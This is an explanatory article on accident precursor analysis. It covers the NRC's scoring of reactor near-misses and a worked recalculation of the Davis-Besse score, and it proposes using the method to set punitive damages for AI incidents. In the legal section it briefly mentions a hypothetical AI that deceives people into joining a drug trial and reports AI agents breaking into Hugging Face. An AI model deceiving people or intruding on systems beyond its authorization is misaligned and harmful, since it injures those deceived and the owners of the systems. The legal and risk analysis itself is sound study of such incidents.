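# Accident precursor analysis: measuring the risk in a single near-miss, and its possible use in court for AI incidents

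## What is an accident precursor, and why would a court want to measure one?

Accident precursor analysis estimates how close an incident came to being a disaster. The analyst starts from a real event, such as a pump that failed to start, and calculates the probability that the rest of the accident would have followed. Engineers developed the method for industries in which disasters are rare and very damaging. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, has the best-developed program and has scored reactor incidents since 1979. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has more recently proposed a kind of damages award for artificial intelligence (AI) incidents that would require a similar number, and precursor analysis might be one way to calculate it.

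### Near-misses and precursors

An accident precursor is an event or condition that contains some, but not all, of the steps of a possible accident. A near-miss is an incident that did little or no harm but could have become a disaster if a few more things had gone wrong. The terms overlap, and specialists use them so loosely that the National Academy of Engineering, which advises the US government, gave participants in a 2003 workshop a page of definitions. That page, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), describes a near-miss as an almost complete accident, missing only one event, and therefore as a particularly severe precursor. For example, a valve that sticks is a precursor even if nothing else goes wrong that day, but if most of the other steps of the accident also happen, the day's events are a near-miss.

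What stopped the accident matters as much as what went wrong. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light at a busy intersection and hits nobody. A collision needed only another car in the way, which is likely at a busy intersection. The paper also mentions a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in the mid-1990s. The workers who might have been hurt happened to be at lunch, and no safeguard had kept them away. An incident stopped by a strong, well-tested barrier was further from disaster than one that ended harmlessly because of the time of day, even if the damage was the same in both.

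Organizations disagree about how broadly to define "precursor." The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) uses a deliberately broad definition that covers any conditions, events or sequences that precede and lead up to an accident, including human errors and earthquakes. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) adds a numerical threshold, under which a reactor event counts as a precursor if it had more than a 1 in 1 million chance of leading to substantial damage to the fuel.

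Only someone who can calculate the chance can use a threshold like that. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned in 2004 that it may be impossible to define precisely which precursors are worth reporting for new or immature technologies, and for systems that nobody has analyzed quantitatively. The committee was not writing about AI, but its warning applies to AI too.

### Why industries study accidents that did not happen

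An industry with few disasters has little to learn from. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that aviation and nuclear power cannot improve by trial and error, because errors can do too much harm. She also notes that a single accident is hard to interpret even after a long investigation, because some of the conditions that preceded it helped cause it and others were coincidental. The people who know most about the accident may also be disputing who is liable.

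Near-misses are more common than accidents. Corcoran suggests that there are roughly ten times as many events at each step down in severity, from accidents to near-misses to lesser failures, but describes the basis for this figure as anecdotal experience. Near-misses are also often easier to investigate, since the equipment is usually intact and the witnesses are alive and more willing to talk. The case for studying them rests on the premise that they share many causes with accidents, as Gnoni, Marais and Saleh argue, so that removing the causes of one helps to prevent the other.

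On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early in poor visibility, and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew had reported it, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The case led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which US pilots and air traffic controllers report dangerous events in confidence.

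According to Tamuz, the system's staff keep reports confidential by removing the names of people and airlines, so that nobody can use a report for discipline or in a lawsuit. In industries without such protection, a plaintiff can often obtain a company's precursor reports after an accident and use them to show that the company knew of the danger. The National Academy of Engineering committee noted that some organizations may therefore prefer to pass on warnings by word of mouth.

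Even with a complete record of near-misses, people can reasonably disagree about how much danger they show. Each near-miss is evidence of danger because something went wrong, but it is also evidence of safety because the accident did not happen. Over time, people tend to give more weight to the evidence of safety.

The space shuttle is the usual example. Insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions that could be checked in photographs. The shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA's engineers and managers came to regard the strikes as inevitable and the risk as acceptable. In 2003 a piece of foam broke through the heat protection on *Columbia*'s left wing, and the orbiter disintegrated on re-entry. Ten years earlier, two risk analysts, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, had estimated the likelihood of this type of sequence, from foam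 strike to burn-through, and concluded that it was high enough to deserve attention.

Their method was probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts model the ways a system can fail and multiply out the probabilities. PRA doesn't guarantee a right answer, but unlike a count of safe landings, it requires analysts to state which further failures would have had to happen for the incident to become a disaster, and how likely each one was.

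### How the calculation works

Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic liquid in a tank that occasionally overheats. Three safeguards keep an overheated tank from releasing a poisonous cloud over the neighboring town. A cooling system brings the temperature down. If the cooling fails, a relief line carries the vapor to a scrubber, which neutralizes it. If the relief line fails, a water spray around the tank catches the escaping vapor. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, independently of the others, so the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails.

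An event tree is a diagram that starts from one event, here the overheating, and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. This tree has four possible endings, written out here as a table for 1,000 overheatings.

| What happens after the tank overheats | Times in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The cooling works | 900 |
| The cooling fails and the relief line works | 90 |
| The cooling and relief line fail, and the water spray works | 9 |
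| All three fail, and the cloud reaches the town | 1 |

The ordinary chance that an overheating ends in disaster is therefore 1 in 1,000, or one-tenth multiplied by itself three times.

Now suppose that one night the tank overheats, the cooling and the relief line fail, and the spray works. Nobody is hurt. To measure how close the town came to disaster, the analyst takes the two failures as given and calculates the chance that the spray would have failed too. Out of 1,000 overheatings, the cooling and relief line both fail in 10, and in 1 of those 10 the spray also fails and disaster follows, so the chance was 1 in 10. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened.

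Although the spray worked that night, precursor analysis treats its success as a matter of chance, with a 1 in 10 probability of failure, much as Corcoran treats the empty intersection. If the analyst also treated the success as a fixed fact, the calculated risk would be zero for this incident and every other near-miss.

The risk was 1 in 1,000 when the tank began to overheat, before anyone knew which safeguards would fail, and 1 in 10 once the cooling and the relief line had failed. Both figures are correct, but they differ by a factor of a hundred, so anyone who wants to base a sum of money on "the risk" has to say which one they mean.

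Engineers also have to estimate each safeguard's 1 in 10 chance of failure. If the plant has tested a safeguard often enough, they can count the failures. Otherwise they can draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the failure of one safeguard back to the parts and actions that could cause it. Suppose the relief line fails if its valve sticks, or if both of the scrubber's pumps stop. If the valve sticks 9 times in 100, and each pump independently stops 1 time in 10, then both pumps stop together 1 time in 100, and the line fails about 1 time in 10. According to the NRC's *Fault tree* page, analysts keep dividing a system this way until they reach parts and human actions for which they have failure-rate data.

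Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The result is misleading if there can be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. If a power cut would disable the cooling, the scrubber and the spray together, and the power is out during 1 in 50 overheatings, then the chance that an overheating leads to disaster is at least 1 in 50, not 1 in 1,000.

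The National Academy of Engineering committee observed that records of past precursors can partly check the assumption. If the cooling and the relief line are independent, they should fail together in about 10 of every 1,000 overheatings. If they fail together in 40, the engineers should suspect a link. They should also stop trusting the 1 in 10 figure for the spray, since whatever disabled the other two safeguards may well have weakened it too.

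### The legal problem

Courts normally make a company pay for harm after it has happened. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this doesn't work for uninsurable harm, meaning harm so large that no defendant or insurer could pay for it, or that no court would survive to judge. A company whose AI system killed a million people would go bankrupt before it had compensated the families, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer little reason to guard against the worst outcomes, which account for most of the expected harm from AI, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil proposes that courts collect earlier, when an AI system does a smaller, payable amount of harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. The court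 would add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, for the catastrophe that the company risked. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and they suffer $10 million of harm. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the punitive award is $2 billion. If the jury instead puts the chance at 0.02 percent, the award is $200 million.

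This is a proposal, not existing law. Weil wrote in 2024 of "formidable barriers" in current doctrine, and was still calling for three changes to the law in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Changing the law would not remove the separate difficulty of estimating the probability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, says that courts would have to estimate the size of the uninsurable risk, and asks AI safety researchers to develop methods for this. Weil thinks the jury would have one advantage, because by the time of the trial a particular system will have failed in a particular way, and how it failed is new information about how dangerous it was to deploy. Precursor analysis is an established way to turn such information into a probability. There are already incidents to try it on. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform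 for sharing AI models. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, described the reported loss of data as fairly benign but noted that more sensitive targets were not hard to imagine. A jury would need to know how likely the worse outcome was. For the chemical tank, the answer came from a short list of safeguards with known failure rates, and it is an open question whether an analysis of an AI incident could find a substitute for them.

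## How does the US nuclear regulator measure how close an incident came to core damage?

The NRC already has computer models that cover every operating nuclear plant in the United States, including the plants' safeguards and their failure rates. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts enter the failures into its model and calculate the chance that core damage would have followed. Core damage is overheating that damages a reactor's fuel. It does not always release radioactivity outside the plant, because the containment building may hold in whatever escapes from the fuel. The NRC's score covers only the chance of damage to the fuel, not harm to anyone outside the plant.

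### How the program began

In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first large PRA of nuclear power. A committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the agency and reported in 1978. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee recommended that the agency make more use of data from working plants and analyze real precursors the way the study had analyzed hypothetical accidents. One reason, according to Coyne's *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024), was doubt about whether the study had included all the important accident sequences. An incident at a real plant could reveal a sequence the study had missed.

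In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. A relief valve had also stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, an incident the NRC later scored at 1 in 1,000. The NRC began the Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979. The agency's special inquiry into Three Mile Island concluded soon afterwards that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically.

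The program's analysts also reviewed older incidents, back to 1969, and have now identified more than 900 precursors. They work in the NRC's research office. When the commissioners approved the program's move there in 1998, they asked that the work stay independent of the staff who license reactors.

### From an incident report to a score

Federal regulations require plant owners to report certain events to the NRC. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor, read 100 to 200 of these reports a year and compare them with a list of criteria. They pass a report on for further analysis if, for example, the plant lost its outside power supply or a safety system could not perform its function, or if they think, from experience, that the event could have led to core damage. They screen out about 85 percent of the reports. The program excludes security-related reports.

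An NRC analyst reviews the remaining events. Sometimes the analyst can rule one out with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions, because if that result falls below the threshold, a more accurate one would too. Other events drop out because the equipment would have worked. In November 2023, for example, staff at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system and declared the system inoperable, but an engineering study later showed that it could still have worked.

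If the event passes this stage, the analyst turns to the NRC's model of the plant. Coyne counts 67 of these models, which follow standard conventions so that analysts can move easily from one plant to another. Their failure rates are industry-wide averages, and the NRC compares its models with the plant owners' models where it can. The analyst changes the model wherever it does not match the plant or the incident, marks the failed equipment as failed, and runs the calculation. Some models omit certain dangers. Only 23 of the 67 cover fires inside the plant, for instance, and for the others the analyst has to judge from other evidence whether fire would push the score over the threshold.

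Operators can often rescue a failing system, and the analyst has to decide how much credit to give them. The analyst first calculates the risk with no credit for recovery, then looks for ways the crew could have repaired the failed equipment or done its job by other means, and adjusts the risk for the chance that they would have succeeded.

The NRC is strict about which backup measures can lower an incident's score. Suppose a reactor shuts down and part of its auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies cooling water after a shutdown, is unavailable. The owner replies that a standby system could have taken over. The NRC gives credit for the standby system only if the plant's documents already described it, procedures for using it existed at the time, the operators had trained on it, and they would have had enough time to use it. It ignores anything the plant added afterwards. Without this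 rule, an owner could lower almost any score by describing a backup that nobody had planned.

The analyst then identifies the most uncertain assumptions and, where possible, repeats the calculation with different values to see how much the result changes. A second analyst and a branch chief check the work, as do division managers if the score is over the threshold. The owner then has 30 days to comment. The owner has access to the same model and can repeat the calculation, though the NRC will probably want documents to support any change. Until 2024 the NRC sent owners only the analyses that scored at least 1 in 10,000, but it now sends them the analysis of every precursor. After this review, the NRC publishes the final analysis.

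### Remembering failures and forgetting successes

The central rule of the calculation is the same as for the chemical tank. Analysts treat equipment that failed in the incident as certain to fail, and give equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing. The NRC's handbook for analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), calls this the "failure memory approach." A component that worked during the incident "still has a failure potential" in the later analysis.

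The NRC's analysts treat the generator's failure as fixed and the pump's success as a matter of chance. No fact about the incident requires this choice, since both outcomes are equally certain by the time anyone does the calculation. Treating both as fixed would give a score of zero, as it would have for the tank. Treating both as matters of chance would give the failed generator its ordinary failure rate, so the score would be the same as if it had never failed. The NRC's method gives the highest of the three figures.

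The rule makes sense for a regulator, who can use it to estimate how often core damage would follow if the same things failed again. A safeguard that works 99 times in 100 was likely to work during the incident, so its success is little evidence of how much protection the plant had left. But the estimate describes a long run of imagined repetitions, so nobody could have measured it at the plant that day the way they could have measured the temperature of the water.

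Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a diesel generator takes 20 seconds to start supplying power when the plant's rules allow 10, it has violated a legal requirement, but analysts don't count it as failed if 20 seconds would have been soon enough. They count a pump with a slow oil leak as failed if it would have run out of oil during the time the model requires it to run, usually 24 hours. If equipment is worn but still working, they can raise its chance of failure without raising it to 1.

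One failure can also change the odds that other equipment will fail. In one handbook example, a plant has three emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity when outside power is lost, and needs only one of them. Each has a 0.0268 chance of failing to keep running. If their failures were independent, the chance of losing both others after one had failed would be 0.0268 × 0.0268, or about 0.0007.

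But generators sometimes fail together. The NRC estimates from past failures that about 1.1 percent of failure events in a group of three disable exactly two generators, and about 0.35 percent disable all three. Based on these figures, once one generator has failed, the chance that common-cause failures will help disable the other two is 0.0039, more than five times the chance of losing both if generators failed independently. Before the first failure, the chance of losing all three with the help of a common cause was about 0.0001.

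The NRC's software makes this adjustment automatically, but only if the analyst marks the failed generator as "TRUE." If the analyst instead enters a failure probability of 1, the software does not properly update the chance of a common-cause failure, so the handbook reserves that setting for exceptional cases.

The NRC gives no credit for tests showing afterwards that the other generators worked, though objections to its analysis often cite them. Even after one failure, the other two will probably pass a test, so giving credit for a pass would remove the small chance of a shared failure that the analysis is meant to measure. The NRC also defines the shared cause broadly. Poor maintenance may break one part in the first generator and a different part in the second, so the second may be affected even if it does not have the first one's fault.

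This defense is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a thorough inspection that finds nothing wrong is at least some evidence against a shared cause. The NRC accepts that its adjusted figures can be too high or too low, but argues that unadjusted figures would always understate the risk. It allows exceptions, such as when the generators differ in a way the model leaves out, but expects them to be extremely rare.

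### Two measures of risk

The NRC uses one measure for incidents in which something upset the plant and another for faults that lay unnoticed while it ran normally.

An initiating event is an upset that requires the plant's safety systems to respond, such as an automatic shutdown or the loss of outside power. The NRC measures it by its conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which the agency's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines as the probability of core damage given the initiating event and any equipment failures that came with it. The analyst sets the probability of the initiating event to 1, because it happened.

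On July 24, 2024, for example, the first reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The CCDP was 4 in a million. This is the chance that, with the power gone, enough of the backup equipment would have failed to let the core overheat. It does not depend on how rarely the plant loses power.

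A broken pump, by contrast, may go unnoticed for weeks until somebody tests it. If no initiating event occurs in that time, the calculation has no upset to start from, but the plant has still been running with less protection than it should have had. For these faults the NRC calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), which is the risk the fault added while it was present.

Suppose a plant's ordinary rate of core damage is 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years. A fault raises the rate to 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years, and lasts for 92 days. The analyst subtracts the ordinary rate from the higher one and multiplies by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted:

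ΔCDP = (0.0001 − 0.00002) × 92/365 ≈ 0.00002

In three months, the fault added about as much risk as the plant normally runs in a year.

The result depends directly on how long the fault lasted, which is often unknown. Suppose the equipment failed a test 92 days after it had last worked. Ignoring repair time, the analyst counts all 92 days if somebody broke the equipment while shutting it down after the earlier test, or if the cause is unknown. If it corroded and could have failed at any time between the tests, the analyst counts half the period, or 46 days, and the ΔCDP falls to about 0.00001.

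Analysts usually count at most one year of a fault's duration, even for a design error that has been there since the plant opened. If the fault in the example had lasted 20 years, it would score 0.00008 with this limit and about 0.0016 without it. The NRC tells analysts to mention the longer period in words, particularly if a regulatory decision depends on the analysis, but the score does not reflect it.

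If a reactor shuts down while some of its equipment is already faulty, the analyst calculates both measures and reports the higher one.

### The scale

The NRC calls an incident a precursor if its score is at least 1 in 1 million, an important precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. The table below lists these thresholds with the examples in this section.

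| Score | Incident or threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Browns Ferry, Alabama, 1975 |
| 0.3 | Rancho Seco, California, 1978 |
| 0.001 | Threshold for a significant precursor |
| 0.0001 | Threshold for an important precursor |
| 0.00002 | The invented 92-day fault |
| 0.000004 | South Texas, 2024 |
| 0.000001 | Threshold for a precursor |

At Browns Ferry, an engineer looking for air leaks around a firewall seal with a candle started a fire that damaged the control cables of two reactors. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They shut the reactor down by hand and kept it cool with pumps from other systems. A score of 0.4 means that if the same equipment failed in ten such fires, about four would lead to core damage.

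At Rancho Seco, a power supply for some of the instruments failed, the main flow of water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down. Faulty readings indicated that there was still enough water, so the operators did not act promptly to supply more, and a steam generator dried out. An onlooker would probably have thought this much less serious than the fire. The scores are close because the calculation measures how much protection was left, and very little was left in either incident.

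The NRC lists 57 significant precursors. The list excludes Three Mile Island because its core was damaged. Only four of the 57 happened after 1990, and the latest was at Davis-Besse in 2002, with a score of 0.006. The trend is encouraging, although the NRC used simpler calculations until 1992 and accepts that they may have overstated the risk of some events.

An initiating event has to pass a threshold of 1 in 1 million or a threshold specific to the plant, whichever is higher. The plant's threshold is based on the chance of core damage if the plant lost its main feedwater, or the condenser that carries away its heat, and could not restore it. The NRC uses this second threshold because even a routine shutdown in which everything works carries a small chance of core damage, and it does not want to study every one.

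In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana cut off outside power to part of the safety equipment. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), the fire scored 6 in a million and the power loss at South Texas scored 4 in a million. The South Texas event still counted as a precursor and the fire did not, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. Since thresholds differ between plants, the number of precursors in a year can leave out an event that scored higher than one it includes.

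### Separating the owner's fault from everything else

The NRC also has a Significance Determination Process, which scores only failings by the plant's owner, such as a badly written maintenance procedure. It gives each failing a color based on how much the failing added to the probability of core damage. Green means less than 1 in 1 million. White starts at 1 in 1 million, yellow at 1 in 100,000 and red at 1 in 10,000.

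The precursor program counts everything that was wrong at the time, regardless of blame. That includes human errors, breakdowns nobody could have prevented, and equipment out of service for planned maintenance.

The two methods can give quite different results when equipment outages overlap. Suppose bad maintenance leaves one of a plant's two emergency generators unable to run for 15 days, and the other is out of service for unrelated planned work for 7 of those days. Under the Significance Determination Process, the analyst scores the first generator's failure as if the second had been out only as often as usual (about 1.5 percent of the time in the NRC's models). For the precursor program, the analyst splits the period into 8 days with one generator out and 7 days with both out, and adds the two results.

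The precursor program can score a failure even when the NRC does not attribute it to the plant's owner. After a generator failed in 2023 at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, the NRC made a preliminary finding against the owner. After a review, it decided that there had been a minor violation of the maintenance rules but that it could not directly attribute the failure to this. The Significance Determination Process therefore produced no final score. The precursor program's analysts did their own calculation and arrived at 10 in a million for one of the plant's reactors and 5 in a million for the other.

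A court that wanted to make a company pay for the risk it had created would have to make the same distinction. The precursor score includes risk from bad luck and other people's mistakes, so it could be much larger than the part the company was responsible for.

In practice the two systems use the same models and handbook. Since 2006 the precursor program has also accepted the other system's result if it already covers everything that was wrong. The official score is then the color, so the program's annual reports give only a range for many precursors.

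### Recent results

Owners filed 165 reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and 9 of the remaining 24 potential precursors passed the threshold. A tenth precursor came from an inspection at Waterford, where an emergency generator had failed during a 24-hour test and the owner had filed no report. All ten precursors fell between 1 and 10 in a million, although two results, including Waterford's, were still preliminary when the annual report came out in April 2025. The NRC confirmed the Waterford finding as white in June 2025.

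The NRC counts each reactor separately, so one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania accounts for two of the ten. The program recorded 16 precursors involving emergency generator failures from 2022 to 2024, matching its highest count for any three-year period.

The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Only two reached a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, and both started with a loss of outside power. The NRC found no upward trend in any of the groups it tracks, and takes this as a sign that its oversight works.

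The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on June 16, 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) from the same day states that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in the 2025 fiscal year. The NRC reports significant precursors, which are events that score 1 in 1,000 or more, to Congress as abnormal occurrences, so the notice implies that it found none that year.

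On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted to scale back its reactor oversight, including the inspections that feed the program. The vote, steps the agency took in 2025 and changes it has proposed for security inspections will together cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites the industry's improved performance as one reason. The evidence it considered included precursors, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

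If inspectors spend less time at the plants, the program may record fewer precursors without the plants being any safer. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved inspection findings, and in the Waterford case there was no report from the owner.

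## How was the number for the Davis-Besse reactor worked out?

The NRC's score of 0.006 for Davis-Besse measures how much three faults together increased the risk over the year before the plant shut down in February 2002. Only four incidents since 1979 had scored higher, one of them Three Mile Island, according to NRC (2004). NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) contains enough detail for a reader to redo the main steps of the calculation by hand.

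### What the plant's owner found

A six-inch-thick steel cap called the vessel head closes the top of the Davis-Besse reactor and holds in water at about 2,200 pounds per square inch. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head and carry the machinery that moves the control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks.

In February 2002 the owner, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down to refuel it and inspect the nozzles. Three were leaking through cracks. One came loose while workers were repairing it, because acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple into the steel around it. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining held back the water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold pressure. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004),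 an investigation by Congress's audit agency, the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

If the lining had burst, emergency pumps would have replaced the lost water from a storage tank. Before the tank ran dry, the pumps would have had to switch to the sump, a pit where the escaped water collects, and send that water through the reactor again. This is called recirculation. In September 2002 FirstEnergy concluded that loose paint and other debris could block the screen over the sump. In October it identified a flaw in the high-pressure pumps. The pumped water lubricates their bearings, so debris in the water could wreck the bearings.

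### The arithmetic

No accident had begun, so the score is a ΔCDP. It covers the usual maximum of one year, from February 2001 to February 2002.

The analysts first raised the chance of a leak in the NRC's model of the plant to account for the damaged head. The chance of a large leak rose from the ordinary 5 in a million a year to about 0.026, or 1 in 38 (the text of the analysis rounds this to 0.03). The chance of a medium leak rose from 4 in 100,000 to 0.015, and the chance of a small one from 5 in 10,000 to 0.17.

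After a large leak, the main danger was a blocked sump. The analysts gave this a probability of 0.2, and a probability of 0.8 that the plant could not recover from it:

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0042

After a medium leak, the operators would have had to cool the reactor quickly, so that its pressure fell far enough for the low-pressure pumps to take over. The model gives them a 0.06 chance of failing. The plant would then have depended on the high-pressure pumps for recirculation, and the NRC treated those as certain to fail:

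0.015 × 0.06 × 1 = 0.0009

The table adds the smaller contributions.

| How the core is damaged | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak, blocked sump, no recovery | 0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.0042 |
| Large leak, operators fail to start recirculation | 0.026 × 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Medium leak, operators fail to cool the reactor quickly, high-pressure pumps fail | 0.015 × 0.06 × 1 | 0.0009 |
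| Medium leak, blocked sump, no recovery | 0.015 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small leak, operators fail to start cooling the reactor down, high-pressure pumps fail | 0.17 × 0.001 × 1 | 0.0002 |
| Everything else in the model | | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.0062 |
| Ordinary risk for one year, to subtract | | 0.00006 |
| ΔCDP | | 0.0061 |

The NRC rounds the result to 0.006. More than two-thirds of it comes from large leaks, even though a small leak was about six times as likely. These figures can be checked against the column of conditional probabilities in the original. The NRC also lists an increase for each sequence of events, but notes that those increases do not add up to the total.

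### Where the inputs came from

Nobody had watched the cavity grow, so the estimated chance of a leak depends partly on expert judgment. Experts estimated how wide the cavity was a year before its discovery and how long ago the damage had begun. Analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center, combined those estimates with ranges of possible growth rates and simulated the year many times, checking in each run whether the head would have broken and how large the hole would have been. The head held in about 80 percent of the runs. It had a small leak in 16.9 percent, a medium leak in 0.5 percent and a large leak in 2.6 percent. The NRC then added 1 percentage point to the medium leaks for the chance that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head.

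These percentages allow for cavities of different sizes, not just the one the workers found. Oak Ridge estimated that the real cavity would have burst at 2,700 to 3,300 pounds per square inch, well above the normal pressure. The NRC calculated that a cavity of that size all year would have had about a 0.0002 chance of bursting. Letting the size vary raised the chance of a leak to about 0.2, a thousand times higher.

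This follows the same logic as counting a pump's ordinary chance of failing even though the pump worked. FirstEnergy did not know about the cavity, so it was partly luck that the plant shut down before the acid went further. But a pump's failure rate comes from records of many similar pumps, and there were no records of similar cavities. Even the strength of the real one was in dispute. Consultants working for FirstEnergy calculated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000 pounds per square inch. GAO's consultants reported that two cavities Oak Ridge cut into a spare vessel head burst at 2,000 and 2,700.

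The 0.2 for sump failure is also a rough estimate. An earlier study of 69 reactors had assigned numbers to verbal ratings of the chance of blockage, such as 0.4 for "possible" and 0.1 for the grade of "unlikely" closest to "possible." The NRC's analysts could not tell from FirstEnergy's information exactly how much debris would have reached the screen. They judged that the probability after a large leak from the head lay between 0.1 and 0.4, and took the geometric mean, √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2. Until then, the NRC's models had used 0.00005 for sump failure in every kind of accident.

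The 0.8 is the chance that the pumps would have failed with too little water reaching them through the screen. A Los Alamos National Laboratory study of a generic plant had estimated 0.4, partly on the assumption that operators might find water elsewhere. Using that figure would have halved the largest entry in the table, but the NRC rejected it after talking to the plant's staff. The screen could not be flushed backward, and the operators had no procedure for a blocked sump. They did have a procedure for refilling the storage tank after a different kind of accident, but the NRC did not count it because no training or analysis supported using it for this one.

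The evidence about the high-pressure pumps was much firmer. FirstEnergy had them tested in a laboratory under the NRC's oversight, and the tests confirmed that the pumps would fail fairly quickly in water containing fibrous debris.

### How far the answer could move

The NRC examined the uncertainty in its result by changing one major input at a time and recalculating. It did not give a probability distribution for the result because the most important inputs had no well-established distributions. Different assumptions about the damage to the head gave results from 0.003 to 0.03. Different assumptions about the sump gave 0.002 to 0.03, excluding a case of 0.04 that the analysts considered unrealistic. Assumptions about the pumps made less difference, giving results from 0.005 to 0.009.

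All these results are above 0.001, so Davis-Besse was a significant precursor under any of the assumptions. That was enough for the NRC's purposes. A damages award proportional to the probability would depend more on the assumptions, since the highest result would produce an award 15 times as large as the lowest.

The true uncertainty may be wider still. The NRC acknowledged that different experts, or different questions to the same experts, might have produced different estimates of the cavity's growth, but it did not test this. It also did not test what would have happened if the cavity had been found on another date, for example if nobody had noticed the cracked nozzles at another plant that prompted the inspection.

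### Three faults at once

The NRC also scored each fault separately. The damaged head alone would have added about 0.0006 to the probability of core damage. The debris in the sump would have added about 1 in a million, and the faulty pumps about 3 in a million. Together the three added 0.006, about ten times the sum of their separate scores.

The damaged head greatly raised the chance of a leak, which the other two faults would have made far more dangerous. If the sump and pumps had been sound, the largest remaining danger after a large leak would have been that the operators failed to start recirculation, which had a probability of 0.01. The debris raised the chance of losing recirculation to about 0.17. But large leaks are so rare in a plant with a sound head that the debris would hardly have mattered there.

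This makes it hard to divide the risk among the faults. A sound head would have removed nearly all the added risk, a sump free of the extra debris between a third and two-thirds of it, and sound pumps about a sixth. Those shares add up to more than the total. FirstEnergy had let the head corrode, but the pump flaw was part of the plant's original design. A court would have to decide whether a company is responsible for the full danger of its own failing when a fault it did not cause increased that danger.

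### The estimate behind the decision to keep running

The NRC had made a much lower estimate a few months before the discovery. In 2001, after cracked nozzles turned up at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the agency asked similar plants to inspect theirs by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

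Some NRC officials told the GAO that they had relied on a risk estimate for those seven weeks. It covered only the danger that a cracked nozzle would shoot out of the head and cause a medium leak. The NRC put the frequency of this at 0.02 a year and the chance that core damage would follow at 0.0027, a figure supplied by FirstEnergy. Seven weeks is about 0.13 of a year:

0.02 × 0.0027 × 0.13 ≈ 0.000007

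The NRC rounded this down to 5 in a million. It had already reduced the frequency from 0.034 to 0.02. More than two years later, the GAO's consultants asked why, and the agency could say little except that the lower figure was a best estimate. It had not analyzed the uncertainty. Even with these reductions, the yearly rate implied by the NRC's figures was more than five times the level at which its guidelines would normally rule out a change to a plant's license. NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

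The consultants considered the omission of corrosion the most serious flaw. They argued that the NRC should have anticipated the corrosion, since French plants had found corrosion from leaking boric acid and an American industry institute had published test results in 1998. The NRC had concluded in 1994 that leakage from a crack could corrode the head, but it expected the damage to take at least six to nine years to become dangerous and did not treat it as urgent.

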